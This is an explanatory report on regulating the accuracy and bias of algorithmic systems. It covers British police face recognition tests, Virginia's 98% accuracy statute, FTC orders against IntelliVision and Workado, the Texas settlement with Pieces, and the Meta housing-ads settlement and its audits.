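Some public bodies test more of the system than NIST does. The US Department of Homeland Security holds a "rally" that tests products in a simulated field setting. In Britain, the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police already knew from NIST's results that their algorithm performed well. They went to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's counterpart to NIST, to learn how it performed in police work, according to *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*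 reports that Tony Mansfield, an NPL scientist, later told members of Parliament that live face recognition began to show bias against Black people at low thresholds. He believed the police did not use those settings.

The National Physical Laboratory's next test covered searches made after a crime. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the version of Cognitec's software that British police forces used to search the Police National Database. The test reused photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies for actors and extras. The Metropolitan Police had collected the photographs in 2022 to test another company's software. Researchers searched for the volunteers in a gallery of about 180,000 custody pictures. The volunteer was in the gallery in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914.

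With no threshold, the software almost always found the right person, ranking the correct picture first in all but three of the searches where there was one to find. But a search with no threshold returns somebody even when there is no correct picture, so the researchers also tested the software at five thresholds.

| Threshold | People in the gallery found | False positive rate, everyone | False positive rate, White women | False positive rate, Black women |
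|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

The same software could be described as free of false positives or as wrong about most Black women, depending on one setting. The results also support the Rite Aid order's requirement to test combinations of characteristics. At a setting of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people overall, but 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

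ID Tech named Cognitec among the vendors that stood out in NIST's search tests in 2024. But software can rank near the top at a threshold that NIST selects and still do badly at one that a police force selects.

The NPL test still did not fully reproduce a police search. Most of its photographs were good, but detectives may have only a poor still from a security camera. The real database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, over 100 times as many as the test gallery, and a larger gallery would tend to produce more false positives at the same threshold. The test did not cover how officers review the candidates. With only 401 volunteers, it was also too small to show whether the differences at the 0.85 threshold were more than chance.

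The researchers showed that the choice of suspects can matter more than the bias in the software. The people at risk from a false match are those already in the database, and the software tends to confuse people of the same sex and ethnicity. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates when police searched equally for every group. When the researchers adjusted the searches to match actual arrest numbers, the share fell to 9%, a figure that testing the algorithm alone could not have produced.

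The British forces had a good measurement of the bias but were slow to act on it. According to DESIblitz's summary of an investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, police leaders learned of the bias from an earlier NPL review in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. But in the investigation's original report, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey found that forces complained about getting fewer potential suspects and successfully lobbied to use the biased system.

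The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the problem only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police did. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police, in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias and would test it in early 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*.

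### Virginia's 98% rule

Virginia tried to set a passing score for face recognition, which NIST does not do. In 2021, the state barred local and campus police from buying or using the technology unless a statute expressly allowed it (Virginia Public Access Project, 2021). The next year, lawmakers replaced that ban with conditions in the Virginia General Assembly's *VA SB741* (2022). According to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), Virginia would be the first state to require that NIST evaluate face recognition technology for police.

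The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* required any algorithm used by the State Police to have "an accuracy score of at least 98 percent true positives" on one or more relevant datasets in a NIST report. The algorithm also had to show "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. The state's purchasing division could not approve a product that NIST had not evaluated, and vendors had to provide new NIST results every year.

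A true positive rate of 98% is the same as a false negative rate of 2%. The law set no maximum false positive rate and no threshold. Software that reported a match for every face would have a true positive rate of 100%.

The British figures show how such a rule can favor a setting that produces far more false matches. They come from a different laboratory and could not have satisfied the statute, but the same comparison applies. A 98% rule would reject the 0.85 setting, at which the software found 97.4% of people and had a false positive rate of 0.2%. It would accept the 0.70 setting, at which nearly a third of searches for people outside the gallery produced a false match.

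The clause about demographic variation might not have helped, because the law defined neither "minimal" nor "performance." At 0.70, the software found at least 99.5% of the people it should have in every ethnic group and both sexes. A vendor could have presented that as near-perfect equality, even though the false positive rate ranged from 8.4% for White men to 71.6% for Black women.

*Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, noted that a product could qualify under the state's law with a score of 98% on a single dataset. The *2026 Legislative Update* from the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council describes the law as requiring 98% "across all demographic groups." The statute did not require that, so even the state's prosecutors seem to have thought it was stricter than it was.

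The rule makes more sense if lawmakers had detectives' searches in mind. When software always returns a list of candidates, its false positive rate is 100% however good the algorithm is, so the useful measure is how often the right person appears on the list. The law also called for a second examiner to confirm initial findings, and it barred police from citing a match to establish probable cause for a warrant. But lawmakers did not limit the 98% figure to detectives' searches, and they set no accuracy standard for the examiners those searches depend on.

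The Virginia State Police cited NIST's testing loosely. Its *2022 Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report* (2024) described NIST's periodic tests as quality assurance for the agency's search system, but linked to the results for one-to-one verification rather than search. The report also said that routine maintenance updated the algorithms automatically, so the version in use could have been newer than the one NIST had tested.

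The rule had little practical effect. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services looked for the usage reports that the law required for 2023 and 2024 and found that no police department had reported using the technology (*Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies*, 2025). It then surveyed departments and received 154 usable replies. Three departments said they had used face recognition. Two of them had withheld their data to protect investigations, and the third did not know it had to report. Departments that had never considered the technology most often cited a lack of money, and only a handful mentioned the difficulty of complying with state policy or reporting rules. The State Police reported no searches in those years and gave up their system in March 2024.

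The 2022 act expired on July 1, 2026. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* shows that the earlier ban has returned for campus police, and the 2021 law had treated local police the same way. That ban never covered the State Police (Insurance Journal, 2022), so they now appear to be subject to neither the ban nor the 98% rule.

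## What must a company prove when an order covers only its accuracy claims?

Virginia required face recognition software to reach 98% accuracy, a figure the state chose. When the FTC accuses a company of exaggerating how well its AI works, the company has usually chosen the figure itself by advertising it. The resulting order forbids the company to make performance claims unless it has evidence for them, so it has to test only if it wants to make such a claim.

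### Evidence before the advertisement

Advertisers in the United States must have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before they publish it. The FTC announced this rule in a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer. It warned that an unsupported claim would break the law even if it was true, according to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review article on the case. The FTC explained in a 1984 policy statement that a factual claim about a product implies that the seller has good grounds for it, and that customers rely on this. A seller without those grounds therefore misleads customers even if the claim turns out to be true.

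A company that advertises a level of proof, with words such as "tests prove," must have that proof. Otherwise, the FTC decides how much evidence the company needs by considering the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts think is reasonable. Software that can get a student accused of cheating should therefore need better evidence than software that sorts holiday photographs.

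Evidence that a company gathers after making a claim does not undo the violation, though the FTC may consider it when deciding whether to sue or how broad an order to seek. Without this timing rule, a company could advertise first and test only if it were investigated.

The rule also makes cases easier to prove. The FTC does not have to show substantial injury in a case against an advertiser, whereas it would have had to against Rite Aid. It can ask what evidence the company held on the day the claim appeared, then check whether that evidence supports the claim.

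### IntelliVision and the NIST rankings

IntelliVision, a California company, sells face recognition software to manufacturers and other large buyers. The software is used in a home security system that residents access by scanning their faces. Between late 2018 and early 2024, the company's website advertised that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and was trained on "millions of faces." The company also told trade customers that the software was among the most accurate on the market and advertised that no photograph or video could fool it.

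The FTC used NIST's results against IntelliVision. The company had submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and the scores NIST published showed error rates that differed by sex and region of birth, according to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*. As of December 19, 2023, none of the company's algorithms ranked among the 100 with the lowest false negative rates. NIST compares algorithms at a fixed false positive rate, so IntelliVision could hardly argue that it had accepted more misses in return for fewer false matches. The FTC also alleged that the "millions of faces" were images of about 100,000 people, plus altered copies.

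IntelliVision's mediocre public ranking was evidence of deception because it contradicted the company's boast. The FTC would not have had this case against a competitor with identical software and more modest advertising.

The claim about bias was harder to judge because people disagree about what bias means. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that unequal error rates are not necessarily the best definition and that the FTC was not choosing a definition. But IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, so in his view it had to be able to prove the claim under every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates. A company's own vague wording is therefore a risk to it, though it can benefit from a legislature's vague wording, such as Virginia's "minimal performance variations."

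The FTC made the order final in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025). IntelliVision may not describe its software as accurate, unbiased or able to detect spoofing without "competent and reliable testing" to support the claim. Under the FTC's definition, the testing must draw on professional expertise in the field, and qualified people must conduct and evaluate it objectively, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate and reliable.

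IntelliVision must also document the dates, methods and results of these tests, the source and number of the images, and the number of different people in them. Counting people separately from images would have exposed the claim about millions of faces. The company must record any technique it used to alter the images and any demographic information it collected. It must also keep results that contradict a claim, which makes it riskier to run ten tests and advertise the best one.

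The order does not set a maximum error rate or appoint an outside assessor. IntelliVision can test its own software or rely on someone else's tests. If it can't get all of an outside tester's records, it need only keep those that are reasonably available. This exception fits tests by NIST, which does not share its pictures with developers. The order lasts 20 years but requires only one routine compliance report, after the first year. From then on, the FTC learns about the testing only if it asks, and the company has ten days to respond.

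In light of the case, an article on Mondaq advises other vendors to enter NIST's tests, or similar ones, and to keep their claims in line with the published results.

### Workado's 98% detector

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI model had written a text. Until June 2024 it advertised the tool as 98% accurate, sometimes 98.3%, mainly to marketers, students and other writers. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the figure came from someone else's test of a different task.

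Workado had neither built nor tested the underlying model. It used a free one that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Sivesind and Winje's *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* reports that their academic detector of this type was 98.2% accurate on similar abstracts. Workado advertised roughly the same accuracy for blog posts, marketing copy and the output of several other AI models.

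The students had also published much worse results for non-academic text. The model's best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%. It recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

In announcing the case, the FTC called 53% the accuracy rate and quoted an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss." That confuses two measures. Suppose both of the students' figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts. For every 2,000 texts, the results would then have been:

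| | Flagged as AI | Accepted as human |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AI-written texts | 532 | 468 |
| 1,000 human-written texts | 42 | 958 |

A coin toss would have flagged about 500 of the human texts, while the detector flagged 42. On these assumptions, the detector rarely mistook human writing for AI writing but missed nearly half of the AI writing. Workado's claim of 98% accuracy was still far from true.

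The order took effect in August 2025. Whenever Workado makes a claim about how well its detectors work, it must have evidence that is sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness by the standards of the relevant field. The standard closely resembles the one in the Rite Aid order, but it applies to advertising instead of deployment.

Workado's duty to keep records goes further than IntelliVision's. The FTC requires it to preserve:

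- the test data, with documents on their sources and on how many examples belong to each category;
- the reasons for its choice of test methods and measures;
- any steps it took to keep training examples out of the test, since a model can do well on text it has already seen;
- its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the product's expected uses;
- statistical analyses, including confusion matrices, which count right and wrong answers by category, as in the table above.

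The fourth item directly addresses what went wrong. Workado would have struggled to justify using research abstracts to test a tool for marketing copy.

The company must send the FTC a sworn compliance report one year after the order and then annually for three more years, so the first was due in August 2026. It also had to email subscribers about the settlement. It is still uncertain what evidence would satisfy the FTC. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards for proving claims about AI performance are still developing. The trade site Everything-PR (2026) reports that the agency proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy in July 2026.

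Customers may not see the evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to post an online statement about the supporting evidence within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty, although its definitions still refer to a "Public Statement" provision, presumably left over from an earlier draft.

Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to go further and require independent testing. EPIC (2025) argued that ordinary buyers cannot test an AI product and that Workado had shown why sellers should not check their own. It cited hospital software for predicting sepsis, which its maker had marketed as 76% to 83% accurate. A later study of 27,000 patients found that the software missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. The other group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also wanted Workado to publish the detector's performance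 on its website.

The FTC refused these requests, replying that Workado's evidence could include independent testing and that the existing terms were adequate for the alleged deception. Workado therefore decides whether to have anyone else check its product, much as the Rite Aid order left biometric testing to the retailer.

### Pieces and the rare error

In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI product summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 (a hallucination is a false statement that a model generates). At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*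 (2024). The office called the company's figures "likely inaccurate" but gave no other estimate in its announcement. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on the products.

Establishing such a low rate takes a very large test. Suppose the rate is per summary, and reviewers check a random sample and find no severe errors. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* summaries is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries. Pieces had enough summaries for a sample that size, having generated more than 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. But someone with medical knowledge would have to compare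 each sampled summary with the patient's records.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and said its figure was accurate. It had developed its own system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries because the industry has no common one, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024). This is a problem when the advertisement is the standard, because Pieces chose both the advertised rate and which errors were severe enough to count. With a lenient enough definition, almost any product could meet the advertised rate. The FTC could compare IntelliVision's claims with a public ranking, but Texas had no equivalent for medical summaries.

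The company paid no penalty. It says the agreement expires after five years and that the state can end it after one year if asked.

### What a company can do by claiming nothing

The company's own advertising sets the standard, so a regulator does not have to decide how accurate a face recognition system or text detector ought to be. That has probably helped these orders survive a change of policy in Washington. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, partly because it considered the order an undue burden on innovation. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the complaint had not alleged that Rytr itself made material misrepresentations. By contrast, the order against Workado, which the FTC had finalized four months earlier, concerned claims the company itself had made. Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, told Congress in April 2026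 that the agency's cases against deceptive AI companies encourage growth in the market, according to DLA Piper (2026).

But these orders restrict only what a company says about its product. Workado may keep selling the same detector without testing it, as long as it makes no unsupported claims about how well the detector works. In the email to subscribers, whose text the FTC prescribed, Workado even said it hoped they would keep using the tool as a guide to improving their writing. Saying nothing about accuracy may not fully protect the company, since the order also covers implied claims. The name "AI Content Detector" implies that the product detects something, though it doesn't imply any particular error rate.

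The usual reply is that staying silent would hurt a company, because customers want to know whether a product works and investors want to know whether customers will buy it. Pieces advertised its low error rates to win hospital clients, and IntelliVision promoted its accuracy in sales presentations. Competition can also draw out useful information. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* describes how advertisements about the health benefits of cereal set off a competitive cycle that taught the public more about food. The conservative think tank uses the example to argue for weighing harms and benefits before restricting a claim. Its argument also suggests a drawback of the substantiation rule, since some companies will drop true claims if proof is expensive.

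The reply is convincing when the buyer suffers from the product's mistakes. A marketer who pays for a detector wants it to find AI writing, and a hospital has strong reasons to worry about false statements in its records. But Rite Aid's first vendor allegedly disclaimed any warranty of accuracy in writing and still made the sale. The wrongly accused shoppers were not the vendor's customers and had no say in the purchase. IntelliVision's promise of "zero gender or racial bias" suggests that some buyers care about errors that fall on other people, or at least about the embarrassment. Still, a duty that depends on advertising protects those people only if buyers ask about such errors.

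## What happened when an order set a numerical target for Meta's housing ads?

In 2022, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a housing discrimination case with the US Justice Department and agreed to change how its software decides who sees housing ads. The two sides then set numerical targets for the change, something the Rite Aid order did not do. Orders that police accuracy claims, like those against IntelliVision and Workado, do little for people who are never shown an ad for an apartment. Those people don't know what they missed, and the landlord who paid for the ad may not know who was left out.

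Meta met the targets in every period for which the department published a report. Independent researchers later found that the new system made audiences more racially balanced. They also found that ads reached fewer people for the same money, which the targets allowed.

### The case against Meta

The Fair Housing Act bans discrimination because of race, color, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. The settlement came nearly six years after ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers keep African Americans and others from seeing some ads. Facebook had already restricted these options under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group.

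However, an advertiser's choices only determine who is eligible to see an ad. Meta's software selects which of those people see it, and it can favor one group even if the advertiser doesn't intend it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside audit that found demographic bias in two of Meta's audience tools despite the 2019 changes.

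The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, after the federal housing department had investigated and charged the company. It alleged that Meta used information related to sex and race to predict which ads would interest which users, so that the people who saw a housing ad differed by sex and race from the people the advertiser had made eligible. The Justice Department argued that this was illegal disparate impact, meaning that the software affected protected groups differently. It also objected to Special Ad Audience, a tool that helped advertisers find people who resembled their existing customers.

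Meta denied wrongdoing. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. That was trivial for a company of Meta's size, so the settlement mattered for the changes it required. Meta had to stop offering Special Ad Audience for housing ads and build what the settlement called a Variance Reduction System, to bring the audience that saw each ad closer to the audience eligible to see it. A federal court in New York entered the settlement as a final judgment, which made it a consent decree.

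The settlement did not at first say how much closer the audiences had to be. Meta had until December 2022 to build the system, and both sides had to try to agree on targets that month. The settlement would run until June 27, 2026 if they agreed and expire at the end of 2022 if they didn't. On January 9, 2023, the parties told the judge in a letter from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) that they had agreed. The government had said it would resume the lawsuit if the system did not work as promised, according to IoT World Today's *Meta Unveils New Ad Algorithms to Settle DOJ Lawsuit*.

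This timetable gave both sides a reason to settle on a number. It also meant that Meta negotiated the targets after building the system, when it could estimate what the system would achieve.

### How the system changes who sees an ad

Advertisers label their own housing ads, and Meta looks for any they miss. The settlement required Meta to report every four months how many false positives and false negatives it had found in a sample of these classifications. False negatives matter more because the system doesn't apply to housing ads that lack the label.

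Whenever Meta has space to show someone an ad, the eligible ads compete in an automated auction. Imana and colleagues give the formula for an ad's score:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a given person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Most advertisers set only a budget and let Meta choose each bid. If the software predicts that men are more likely to click on an ad, the ad will win more auctions for men's attention, so men will see it more often.

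While an ad is running, the Variance Reduction System periodically measures who has seen it, then raises or lowers its bid for the next viewer. Suppose an ad has a bid of 10, an action rate of 2% and a quality score of 0.10. Its total value is 0.30, so it loses to a rival ad with a total of 0.32. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total rises to 0.34 and the ad wins.

The software that adjusts the bids receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of the imbalance, but not the viewer's sex or race. It has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to reduce the imbalance. Meta doesn't tell advertisers how the system has changed their bids or costs.

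### From a formula to a pass mark

The parties had to define imbalance before they could limit it. An impression is one showing of an ad to one person. For each ad, Meta compares each group's share of the impressions with the share it would have received if the ad had reached the eligible audience evenly. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

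Meta calculates it separately for sex and for estimated race. The shares below are invented.

| Group | Eligible share | Delivered share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55% | 63% | 8 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 17% | 3 points |
| African American | 15% | 10% | 5 points |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The differences add up to 16 points. That sum counts each misplaced impression twice, once for the group that gained it and once for the group that lost it, so the variance is half the sum, or 8%. To match the eligible audience exactly, Meta would have to move 8% of the impressions from White users to Hispanic and African American users.

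The settlement set the share of ads whose variance had to stay within each of two limits, 5% and 10%, and called this share "coverage." Meta had to meet interim targets in April and August 2023 and the final targets, shown below, by the end of that year.

| | Variance limit | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with more than 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
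| Sex | 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race | 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

These targets are easier to enforce than the Rite Aid order's "likely to be accurate" standard. If only 80% of Meta's larger housing ads had met the 10% limit for race, neither side would have needed an expert to show that the company had missed its target.

But the limits are looser for small groups than they seem. The ad in the example above passes with a variance of 10%, even though African American users received a third less than their eligible share. If a group makes up a tenth of the eligible audience, an ad can reach nobody in it and still have a variance of only 10%. The targets also let almost a fifth of the larger ads exceed the 10% limit for race by any amount.

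Meta calculates the eligible share from everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on its platforms in the past 30 days, giving more weight to people who saw more ads. Imana and colleagues say the weight depends on ads of every kind. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checked Meta's compliance, says in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) that it depends only on housing ads. If Guidehouse is right, past discrimination could affect the baseline, because a group that had seen few housing ads would count for less.

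### What Guidehouse could check

The settlement required an independent assessor, called a reviewer. Meta proposed Guidehouse for the role and paid it, but the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. Every four months, Meta prepared a compliance report and Guidehouse verified it. Guidehouse's reports appeared on a government website, unlike most of the assessments under Rite Aid's 2010 order.

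For each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, Meta gave Guidehouse a coded identifier, the eligible and actual impressions for each group, and the variance Meta had calculated. Guidehouse recalculated the variances and the coverage, then compared them with Meta's figures and the targets. These were the results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions at the 10% limit:

| Period ending | Target, sex | Result, sex | Target, race | Result, race |
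|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 82.6% | 89.7% | 72.2% | 77.2% |
| August 2023 | 87.2% | 94.5% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| December 2023 | 91.7% | 94.8% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| August 2024 | 91.7% | 95.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |

Guidehouse also verified that Meta had met its targets for January to April 2024. Guidehouse's figures differed from Meta's by 0.0% in all the results above.

That agreement is weak evidence that Meta's figures were accurate, because both companies had applied the same formula to the same totals. Guidehouse did not receive records of individual users or impressions, so it would have repeated any mistake Meta made in counting impressions. It also did not run test ads, and Imana and colleagues say it received no information on costs.

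The assessor formally had more power than this. Meta had to provide any information necessary to verify compliance, and the court could settle disputes over what that included, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. But complying meant reaching the agreed percentages, so an assessor hired to check them had little reason to ask how many people saw the ads or what the ads cost.

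To partly make up for the missing records, Guidehouse created a million synthetic users with surnames, ZIP codes and sexes, matched them with 1,000 synthetic ads, and compared how Meta's software and its own software handled them. These tests mattered most for race, which Meta doesn't record but estimates from surname and ZIP code using a standard statistical method. Meta assigns a person to a group only if the estimated probability exceeds 50%. It then adds random noise to the group totals so that nobody can work out the estimate for a particular person.

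Guidehouse found in the first report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), that the noise raised the average variance in synthetic data from 5.0% to 6.7%. One ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on the same impressions. A single ad's reported variance for race could therefore be far from the true value. On average, though, the noise made Meta's results look worse, so it probably didn't help the company meet its targets. Guidehouse later identified situations in which the noise could help, such as when many ads have few impressions, but concluded that they did not change its findings.

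The synthetic tests also exposed a fault in how Meta estimated each ad's eligible audience. Meta based the estimate on a sample that was supposed to include 6,000 people when enough were available. While examining the results of Guidehouse's tests in late 2023, Meta discovered that its software had been returning smaller samples without raising an alert. In the five weeks with data, about 27% of the samples were incomplete. Guidehouse assumed the worst case, in which every ad with a very small sample was a failure, and estimated that the fault had inflated coverage by at most 0.13 percentage points. Meta still passed, because it had beaten every target by at least 1.2 points.

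An assessor without access to the raw data helped find an error in how Meta measured its own performance. The margin in that period was narrow enough that a larger error might have changed the compliance result.

Guidehouse's reports also show that the targets did not cover every housing ad. In 2023, Meta counted only ads that started and finished within the same four-month period, so an ad that ran from April to June was not counted in either period. From 2024, it planned to count each ad in the period when it ended, regardless of when it started.

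### An outside test for $20 an ad

Imana and colleagues, of Princeton University and the University of Southern California, tested the system without Meta's help. They ran each ad twice, once labeled as a housing ad, which switched the system on, and once without the label. Leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They expected that, with the system off, the hair ad would reach mostly Black women and the golf ad mostly White men.

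The researchers built their audiences from North Carolina's public voter records, which include race and sex. Each list had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it reports their region. The researchers therefore chose Black voters from some regions and White voters from others, so that a viewer's region revealed their race.

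Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. Six ad designs, three audiences for each, and separate tests for race and sex made 36 pairs of ads. The 72 ads would have cost at most $1,440, and anyone with an ordinary advertising account could have run them.

The system reduced variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 comparisons, and to below 5% in 15 of them. The comparisons used small ads in one state, none of them for housing, but they are the best public evidence that the system changed who saw ads as well as what Meta reported.

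The system had less to correct for sex. Without it, variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 comparisons, or 83%, close to the final target of 84.5% for ads of this size. This was true even though the researchers had chosen several of the ads because they expected them to skew. Real housing ads may skew more by sex than these did, but the result suggests that the target for sex may have required little change.

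The study's main weakness is its baseline. Only Meta knows each ad's true eligible shares, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the audiences of all the ads that ran with the system on. Those ads were bound to look fairly close to their own average. If the system had steered every ad toward the same wrong mix, the researchers would have missed it.

A separate check makes that unlikely. Meta could not match every voter on the lists to an account, and it matched more White voters than Black ones. Judging by the number of accounts it did match, the reachable audience was about 43% Black and 57% White, close to the estimated baseline of 42% and 58%.

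### Fewer people for the same money

Ads with the system on reached a more balanced audience, but on average they reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per 1,000 people reached. These two figures largely reflect the same result, since every ad had the same budget. The two ads in each pair used separate audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other, so differences in competition could explain some of the gap in an individual pair.

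In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad when the system was on. This happened to Black and White users in one race comparison and to women and men in all three sex comparisons. The researchers call this "leveling down" because the favored group loses access and the other group gains none.

The targets allowed Meta to reduce variance by showing an ad less often to the overrepresented group. Suppose men and women have equal eligible shares, and an ad gets 600 impressions from men and 400 from women. Its variance is 10%. Cutting the men's impressions to 400 brings the variance to zero, but no additional women see the ad. The researchers recommend a rule that total impressions must not fall, which would prevent this.

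Researchers also tested a simpler method, replacing one $20 campaign with the system on with four $5 campaigns, one for each combination of race and sex. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group at a lower cost. Landlords couldn't do this themselves because they usually don't know their audience's race, and the settlement barred Meta from letting housing advertisers target protected groups. Meta could split the budget for them, using the estimates it already makes. The test doesn't prove that this would work for all housing ads, but it suggests that the higher cost came from Meta's design and could be avoided without giving up fairness.

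### What the targets left out

The formula counts impressions rather than people, so the variance can be zero even when an ad reaches far more men than women. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women each account for half the impressions. If they also make up equal shares of the eligible audience, the variance is zero, though 100 times as many men have seen the ad. The researchers recommend counting the people reached in each group instead.

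The targets also count ads equally, regardless of how many impressions each one gets. To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues examined nearly 33,000 political ads that ran on Meta's platforms in 2024, assuming that housing ads vary similarly in size. The target for race allowed 19% of the larger ads to exceed the 10% limit. Those exceptions would account for about 19% of impressions if Meta chose them at random, but 78.9% if it chose the largest ads.

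There is no evidence that Meta did this. Its results in late 2023 point slightly the other way, since 82.3% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the 10% limit for race, compared with 81.3% of all ads with at least 300. But that comparison doesn't separate out the very largest ads. Separate targets for small and large ads would close the loophole, and Guidehouse already had the impression counts needed to check whether the biggest ads were the ones that failed.

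The system is also limited to race and sex, as Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn based on the study. The government had alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin as well. Some of these would be hard to measure, since a surname and a ZIP code are little help in determining whether someone has a disability.

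The system does not address combinations of race and sex either, although Meta has estimates of both. Suppose Black women, Black men, White women and White men each make up a quarter of the eligible audience. An ad shown only to White women and Black men, in equal numbers, has zero variance for race and zero for sex, even though Black women and White men never see it. The Rite Aid order would have required the company to look for this kind of problem.

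### The same system without a target

Meta voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads, for which the court had set no targets. Imana and colleagues compared the three categories by running the hair product ad under each label, with three different audiences.

| How the researchers labeled the ad | Black share of the audience |
|---|---|
| No label, system off | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
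| Housing | 43–44% |

The housing version had an estimated eligible share of 42% and was well within the 10% limit. The employment and credit versions exceeded that limit in every run, and their results were closer to those of the ad with no system.

Meta may well have tuned the system to meet the targets where a court could punish it for missing them and accepted looser results elsewhere. It has not published any targets for employment and credit ads, so outsiders can't tell whether it was falling short of its own standard or had set a lower one. The evidence is also thin, because it comes from one ad design for a product that was neither a job nor a loan, and the researchers judged all the versions by a baseline estimated from ads labeled as housing. Still, the image, budget and type of audience were the same across versions, and the gap appeared with all three audiences. An employer reading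 about Meta's voluntary expansion would probably have expected the system to work as well for job ads as for housing ads.

### After the published reports

The published reports on Meta's compliance stop at August 2024, nearly two years before the settlement's term was due to end on June 27, 2026. The Justice Department's case page lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest covering May to August 2024. That page was last updated in January 2025, as was the federal prosecutors' page, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025). Five more full reporting periods ended before June 2026, so the published reports cover only half of the total. Meta and Guidehouse may have kept reporting to the department without anyone publishing the results.

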